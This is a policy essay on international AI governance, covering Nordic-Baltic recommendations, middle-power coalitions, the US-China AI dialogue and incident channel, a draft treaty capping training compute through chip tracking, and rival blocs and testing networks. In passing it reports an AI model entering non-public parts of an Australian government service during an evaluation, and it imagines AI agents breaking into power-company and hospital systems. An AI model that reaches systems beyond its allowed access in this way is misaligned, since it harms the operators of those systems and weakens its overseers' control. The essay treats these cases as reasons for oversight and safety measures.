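The eight Nordic and Baltic countries already cooperate closely, and none is home to a leading frontier developer. On 6 November 2026, a forum of officials, companies and researchers from the region agreed on 17 recommendations on AI cooperation. New Nordics AI's *Pohjoismaiden ja Baltian maiden yhteinen tekoälyfoorumi esittelee suosituksia tekoäly-yhteistyön tiivistämiseksi* (2026) highlights five of them, which concern resilience, health care, energy and digital infrastructure, rules for a common AI market, and education. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety the first priority of the eight countries' digital cooperation in 2027, which would be a clear change of emphasis.

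Preventing a catastrophe is not one of the five, but the first would reduce critical dependencies, which could help the region cope if a foreign government or company cut off its access to services.

The eight Nordic and Baltic countries have little market power by themselves. Six belong to the EU, where they have about 6% of the population, so they would need larger partners to pass or block a law. It would be easier for the eight to agree on how to report incidents, to train evaluators together, and to write the same safety conditions into government contracts. Leaders of six of the eight had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call when it was launched, but those of Sweden and Lithuania had not.

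The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It encourages members to adopt national policies, build skills and infrastructure, and manage risks, but it does not bind them. Latin American governments have issued joint declarations on AI since 2023 but have no comparable regional strategy. A student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute examined this difference in July 2026.

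A common framework gives small governments a text to start from and a body that can speak for them. This could matter when governments negotiate who pays for the second request of the Finnish-Norwegian call, access to expertise in every region. Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories, and Sierra Leone took part in the Paris meeting, but no Latin American leader was on the September list. The three African countries are a small fraction of the African Union's 55 members and may have had their own reasons for taking part, so their involvement can't be credited to the African strategy.

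Latin America's record on nuclear weapons also suggests that the present gap need not last. But Argentina and Brazil had their own nuclear plants to inspect. An African or Latin American agency for frontier AI would have few, if any, developers to inspect, so it would have to concentrate on how people and governments use foreign models.

### Dependence and divided interests

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, the coalition's market may matter less than its weaknesses elsewhere, since many members rely on the United States for military protection, cloud computing and payment systems. Washington could respond to an AI rule by imposing tariffs or casting doubt on an alliance, without having to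 discuss AI. The EU's carbon border charge is a warning, because the EU promised the United States flexibility before any importer had paid it.

The United States could also offer members separate deals. In the market example, the coalition can secure a three-month delay as long as its members account for at least 25% of the developer's profit. If a country with 2% leaves in return for guaranteed access to American models, the other members still have 33% and get the delay, so the country that left gets both the deal and the extra safety. Five such countries can leave without changing the result, but if a sixth leaves, the share falls to 23% and the developer stops complying. This is the same temptation to leave that limited Barrett's coalitions to three members.

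One reply is that a coalition is much harder to break up when its rules are modest. The developer in the example will accept tests as long as coalition members account for at least 2.5% of its profit, so most members could leave without ending the tests. Another is that dependence on foreign models is a reason to act soon, before hospitals and armies rely on them. Neither reply does much to support rules that would place heavy burdens on developers or the American government.

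The members also disagree about how to regulate AI. ECFR wrote in early 2026 that most middle powers were not interested in regulating it together, and gave Japan's and India's light rules as examples. The Finnish-Norwegian call for mandatory testing has since weakened that claim, because many governments have endorsed it, but neither Japan nor India was on the first list of endorsers. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, attended the Paris meeting and supported exchanges on risk assessment, but insisted that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

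Even signatories have conflicting interests. The United Arab Emirates is building a huge data-centre complex with American companies, so it has a lot to lose from a dispute with them. European governments want safer models but also want their own developers to grow. Signatories may still be able to agree on what an evaluator must check, since a country can accept a common test and decide for itself how to respond to the result.

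Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison or companies with fines in the billions.

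The European half of this advice is compatible with the call, because the EU can use its existing powers while other governments negotiate. A successful case would also make a joint market condition more credible. The American half depends on a government outside the coalition. Punishment after an accident is also a weak safeguard against a catastrophe that no fine could repair, though the threat of punishment may make executives more careful.

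### What the coalition could enforce

A coalition's powers depend mostly on where an activity takes place and who has to consent:

| | Measures | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| It could enforce | Tests and audits for models sold to its members; safety rules for data centres on its territory; conditions in government contracts | Developers may leave, and most training happens elsewhere |
| It could inform or prepare | Shared evaluations, incident alerts, emergency plans, draft standards and capability thresholds | Others may withhold information or ignore the results |
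| It could not control | Training and internal use of models in the United States and China; the two countries' military AI | Both governments would have to consent |

Members would have to turn the first row into national or EU law, because neither the September call nor the Paris declaration does this. They could start with government contracts, which need little new legislation. A ministry can refuse to buy a model that no independent evaluator has tested.

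Preparation may be worth more than its modest place in the table suggests, because coalition members can prepare without anyone else's permission. Suppose an AI system finds a weakness in software that hospitals use in 30 countries, and attacks one country first. If that country's alert reaches the other 29 within an hour, they can disconnect the software before the attack spreads. The alert reduces the harm, although it doesn't make the AI system safer. Members could also agree in advance who has the authority to shut down a data centre, which would save time in an emergency.

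The value of draft standards is less certain. The coalition could define the capability thresholds that the September call left open, try out the tests, and publish both. The United States or China might later adopt them to save time, but neither would have to.

Chinese companies, and some American and European ones, release finished models that anyone can download and run. Once a model is released this way, no government can control it. A coalition could forbid its own companies to use a dangerous model, but it couldn't recall the copies, and someone outside the coalition could still use one to attack a member.

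## Would a US-China agreement, or a bloc led by either, be enough for AI?

The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, so an agreement between the two alone could cover most frontier training. But they are rivals, and Karatayev and colleagues warned that rivalry can cancel the advantage of starting with the largest players. Each also has, or plans to form, its own group that excludes the other.

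### Which countries can an agreement not do without?

If some developers stopped, others would eventually catch up, and the sooner they could do so, the more the countries missing from an agreement matter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how long catching up would take. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

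| Who stops | Who catches up next | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | A Chinese company | About six months |
| The United States and China, without enforcing the halt elsewhere | The next closest developer | Probably a couple of years |

On these figures, China joining an American halt would add far more time than the American halt would gain alone, but even a joint halt would gain only limited time. In September 2026 President Trump claimed that the American lead was longer, at least a year and perhaps eighteen months, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the United States could pause for about a year without being overtaken. He saw the lead as a reason to keep going and to share little with China.

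Models that anyone can download make it easier to catch up, because an outsider can start from one instead of training its own. In 2024 and 2025 the research group Epoch AI published estimates of how far the best of them lagged the leading models, ranging from about a year to about three months. The gap may have changed since, but a lead that short would not protect anyone for a decade. Two of the best-known downloadable models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, came from a Chinese and an American company respectively. The two governments could therefore stop much of the supply of new ones, but they could not recall copies already downloaded.

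Counting chips requires the cooperation of more governments, because companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machinery. Inspectors who wanted to track new chips from the factory would need access in all four places. Taiwan is the most awkward case, since China claims it and most states do not recognise it. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a member, which is a useful precedent.

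An agreement would need help from six governments at the start, two because of the models their companies train and four because of what their factories make. Inspectors would also have to find chips in data centres in many other countries.

### Chip exports as leverage

The United States already uses chips to pressure China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, it announced new rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rules require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that China threatened countermeasures.

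A government that controls which countries get chips could help enforce an agreement by supplying members and refusing outsiders. But this leverage weakens as China learns to do without American chips. If China got 60% of its new computing power from American chips, it might accept inspections to avoid being cut off. If Chinese factories improved until American chips provided only 20%, a cutoff would take away a third as much, and China would concede less to prevent it.

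There are already signs of this. The H200, made by the American company Nvidia, is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, but they have ordered few. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If he is right about the delay, the United States has some years to trade access to chips for inspections. So far it has used export controls to protect its lead and has not offered to lift them in return for any safety measure.

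China has leverage too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, in response to American tariffs. A chip embargo can therefore bring retaliation, and the two governments may end up bargaining over supplies instead of safety. On 1 December, according to United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險*, China's commerce ministry protested against the limits on foreign computing power and against American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups. It said the sanctions rested on unproven claims of stolen trade secrets.

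### What the two governments announced

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

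The two governments' accounts differ mostly in wording. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but China's official statement kept "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it only for systems far beyond human ability, so a binding text would have to define the term to make clear which systems it covered.

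The two sides also seem to want different things from the talks. Before the November meeting, Bessent expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three possible topics:

1. A common way to grade risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control.
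2. Rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one.
3. A wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

The first two are compatible with Bessent's list, but the third conflicts with American policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump also rejected limits on development, saying after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

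### What an incident channel would need

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November, they also had not said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

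Whether the channel is useful depends on these details. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks online by itself, and the agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials notice within an hour and have to decide whether they are under attack. An American official could call to explain that it was an accident, but only if the company has already noticed and reported the problem. A real attacker would say the same thing, so the caller would have to send convincing evidence, such as records of what the agent did. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what evidence to exchange.

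The example is realistic. OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Australia and the United States are allies, which made it easier to believe that nobody intended an attack. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who supports a hotline, warned that a similar incident between the United States and China could leave each side unsure how to reassure the other.

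A channel like this could reduce the danger that an AI accident starts a war, but it would do little about a developer losing control of a powerful system, except spread news of it faster.

### The November meeting

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would check what the other's armed forces do.

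United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set a separate dialogue between officials for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade talks. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

Running the dialogue through trade talks helps because Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, already meet regularly and have authority to make deals. But it also exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI.

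Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, but calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Events since September fit that judgement. The two governments agreed fairly easily to talk and to warn each other, which doesn't slow either country's progress, but neither has offered to limit what its companies build.

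### A draft treaty with two leading parties

Scher and colleagues wrote a full draft of a much more demanding agreement. The United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, and every other country could join. The draft relies on a practical fact about frontier training, which is that it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Governments would check compliance in five steps:

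1. They find the advanced chips that already exist, using sales records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.
2. They track new chips from the factory.
3. They allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors at the monitored sites check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
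5. The coalition forbids training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and must approve and monitor those above 10²².

The draft would cap training compute at a tenth of the level where the EU AI Act's stricter duties begin. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted maximum to train, and gpt-oss-120b about five times. Companies could keep using models they had already trained, but could not legally train new ones above the cap.

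The limit on unmonitored chips makes cheating slower and easier to notice, but not impossible. If each H100 carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat could try to link a hundred such groups over the internet, at a cost of about $50 million. In theory they would reach 10²⁴ in a week, although splitting the training run across so many sites would slow it down a great deal.

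Limits on computing power also become less effective as methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts some research as well. This is the hardest part to verify, because a small team can work on an idea without a data centre. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and a government that wanted to cheat would choose loyal researchers.

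### Few parties in charge, many parties bound

The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit other states that are powerful or have special influence over AI development, such as a country that makes AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue for keeping the council small because an agreement is easier to change when few parties must consent. They still want nearly every country to join the agreement and follow its rules.

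The draft separates how many countries make the rules from how many follow them, which supporters of small groups often treat as one question. The Montreal Protocol adapted quickly because its members had given up their vetoes over certain changes. The draft would get a similar result by never giving most members a veto. Two governments could lower a training limit within weeks if an improved method made the existing one unsafe. But either could block the change, and two rivals may disagree more often than twenty allies.

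The agreement would protect the right of the United States and China to gather their own information in addition to international inspections, so neither would have to trust the inspectorate. This resembles nuclear inspection in Argentina and Brazil, but those two countries had similar programmes and little to hide from each other. American AI companies have trade secrets that China would like to see, and Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could expose them.

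The closest precedent for two rivals leading a worldwide agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in 1967, during the Cold War, and nearly every state eventually joined, though France and China did so only in 1992. The NPT let its two sponsors keep their weapons, so it required far less of them than an agreement to halt AI development would require of the United States and China, whose own companies would be restricted most.

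### Would other countries accept it?

By the draft's reasoning, an agreement between the US and China alone would not be enough, because another developer would catch up within a few years. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger. The coalition could offer hesitant countries security guarantees and access to chips for permitted uses. If that failed, it could restrict their chip supply, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a dangerous project.

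The incentives would probably work on most states. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by joining, and would lose its supply of chips by staying out. A country with promising developers, such as France, is harder to predict. Its government would have to close part of a growing industry under rules it had no vote on, while the two countries furthest ahead kept their existing models. A seat on the council might persuade it, but if the council still required every member's consent, each new seat would add another government that could block changes.

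The draft is clearly not feasible at present, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, harm to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. Someone who put the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer the testing and reporting that the two governments have been discussing.

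Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. But Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, and a treaty needs his signature.

### A coalition led by the United States

Reports from the G7 summit in June 2026 described a proposal for an American-led coalition on AI. Such a coalition would start from a strong position because American companies train many of the most capable models, and American allies make most of the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If members agreed on safety tests, they could apply them directly to these companies, which the middle powers cannot do.

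The group's leverage over China would be weaker. It could refuse to sell China chips, but most such restrictions already exist and have not made China accept any limit on AI. It could also offer to admit China later if China accepted inspections, though a coalition that describes itself as a group of democracies can't easily make that offer.

The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation in Tokyo, objected that a closed group of democracies would lack verification and legitimacy. The point about verification needs qualifying, because members could inspect each other's laboratories, which would be useful even without China if much of the danger came from American companies. But they could not check whether Chinese developers were about to overtake them. With a six-month lead, American companies could accept one four-month delay for testing and still be two months ahead. Member governments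 that could not tell whether the lead was six months or two would be tempted to skip the delay.

The objection about legitimacy is strongest if the coalition wants other countries to obey its rules. Much of Africa, Asia and Latin America would have no part in writing them, as with the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Even close allies might also doubt that they would share in the benefits, given the American order that had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models.

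The purpose of such a coalition also matters more than its membership. Members could use their joint lead to test models more carefully, or they could use the group to stay ahead of China, which would give both sides less time for testing. The Trump administration's statements since June suggest the second aim.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further in building an institution. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 states signed up to it in July 2026. China said the organization would promote cooperation on innovation, help countries that lag behind in AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The signatories make up about 15% of UN members and do not include the United States.

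The organisation is attractive to poorer countries, which get little from the United States' approach and cannot afford to train frontier models. China can offer them training, computing power and models they can download and adapt. This is closer to the Montreal Protocol's fund than anything the American side has proposed. Members might also adopt common safety standards along with the technology.

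China's proposal included no inspections and no power to limit what a developer trains. The organisation doesn't need either to share technology, but without them, membership would not show other countries whether Chinese companies were developing AI safely. The Chinese government can regulate those companies by itself, and an organisation that depends on its support is unlikely to restrain them against its wishes. The organisation would have even less influence over American developers. Spreading capable models to more countries could also increase the number of places where someone might misuse them, unless safeguards spread with them.

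A forum with 29 members might still help extend a later US-China agreement to more countries. If China accepted limits, it could ask the other members to adopt them, just as the United States could ask its allies.

### The network of testing institutes

A third group avoids many of these political problems by mostly staying out of politics. In November 2024, government testing bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States founded a network in San Francisco. In 2025 they removed the word "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

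The members test models together and compare methods. In their first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1, a downloadable model, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The finding is modest, but it matters for any treaty because if two inspectors can get different results from the same model, a government accused of breaking a limit will dispute the test.

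The network cannot demand access to a model or delay its release, and China is not a member. Chan suggested that American and Chinese cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Test methods are a good candidate. For example, the two countries could agree on how many times to repeat a test and how to report failures, without showing each other their questions about biological weapons. The institutes could do this before their governments were ready to agree on any limit.

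The five arrangements leave different gaps:

| | Members | Leverage | Verification | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Two | Each government's authority over its own companies | None announced | No limits on development |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Chip supply, shared benefits, sanctions | Chip tracking, inspections and each power's own intelligence | Neither power has agreed to it, and secret research is hard to detect |
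| US-led coalition | The United States and selected democracies | The leading developers and most of the chip supply chain | Possible among members | Chinese developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, including China | Chinese technology and training | None in China's proposal | American developers |
| Testing network | Ten founding members, including the United States but not China | Expertise | Tests of models, usually with the developer's consent | Chinese developers, and models that companies withhold |

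Together, the existing groups include the US, China and many other states, but none of them inspects data centres or limits training. Combining them would therefore not achieve what the draft agreement proposes.

### Could a crisis change this?

Governments sometimes agree after a disaster to measures they had previously refused. The London think tank Chatham House argued in March 2026 that a crisis may open the way to global coordination on AI. Nuclear history gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, and it took effect a month later.

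In both years the negotiators could build on earlier work. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting radioactive releases in 1985, and governments could turn much of their content into a treaty. COVID-19 killed far more people than Chernobyl, but WHO's members had no such text ready and wanted much more from each other. Nearly seven years after the first cases, their Pandemic Agreement is still not open for signature.

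A crisis can also drive governments apart. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, China might treat it as an attack, and both sides might speed up their military programmes. An accident could also be too severe for anyone to learn from. And by the time a crisis came, a strict agreement might already be impossible to verify, because of changes that become more likely with time. Scher and colleagues mention AI that rapidly improves itself, the spread of advanced chips, and new chip factories outside the current supply chain.

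Waiting for a crisis therefore makes sense only if governments prepare for one. The United States and China could define the incidents that their channel covers, name the officials at each end, and require companies to report such incidents to those officials within hours. The testing institutes could try out the capability thresholds that the Finnish-Norwegian call left open. Lawyers could keep a draft treaty up to date, with the numbers left blank, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's staff have begun to do.

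Tracking chips would take longest. Suppose a reliable register takes three years to build, but public pressure after an accident lasts one year. Governments that began after the accident would probably lose support before they finished. If they began now, they would only need to record who buys each advanced chip and where it goes, without committing to a limit. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would later have to find any chips sold without a record, and a government that wanted to hide them would have had years to move them.
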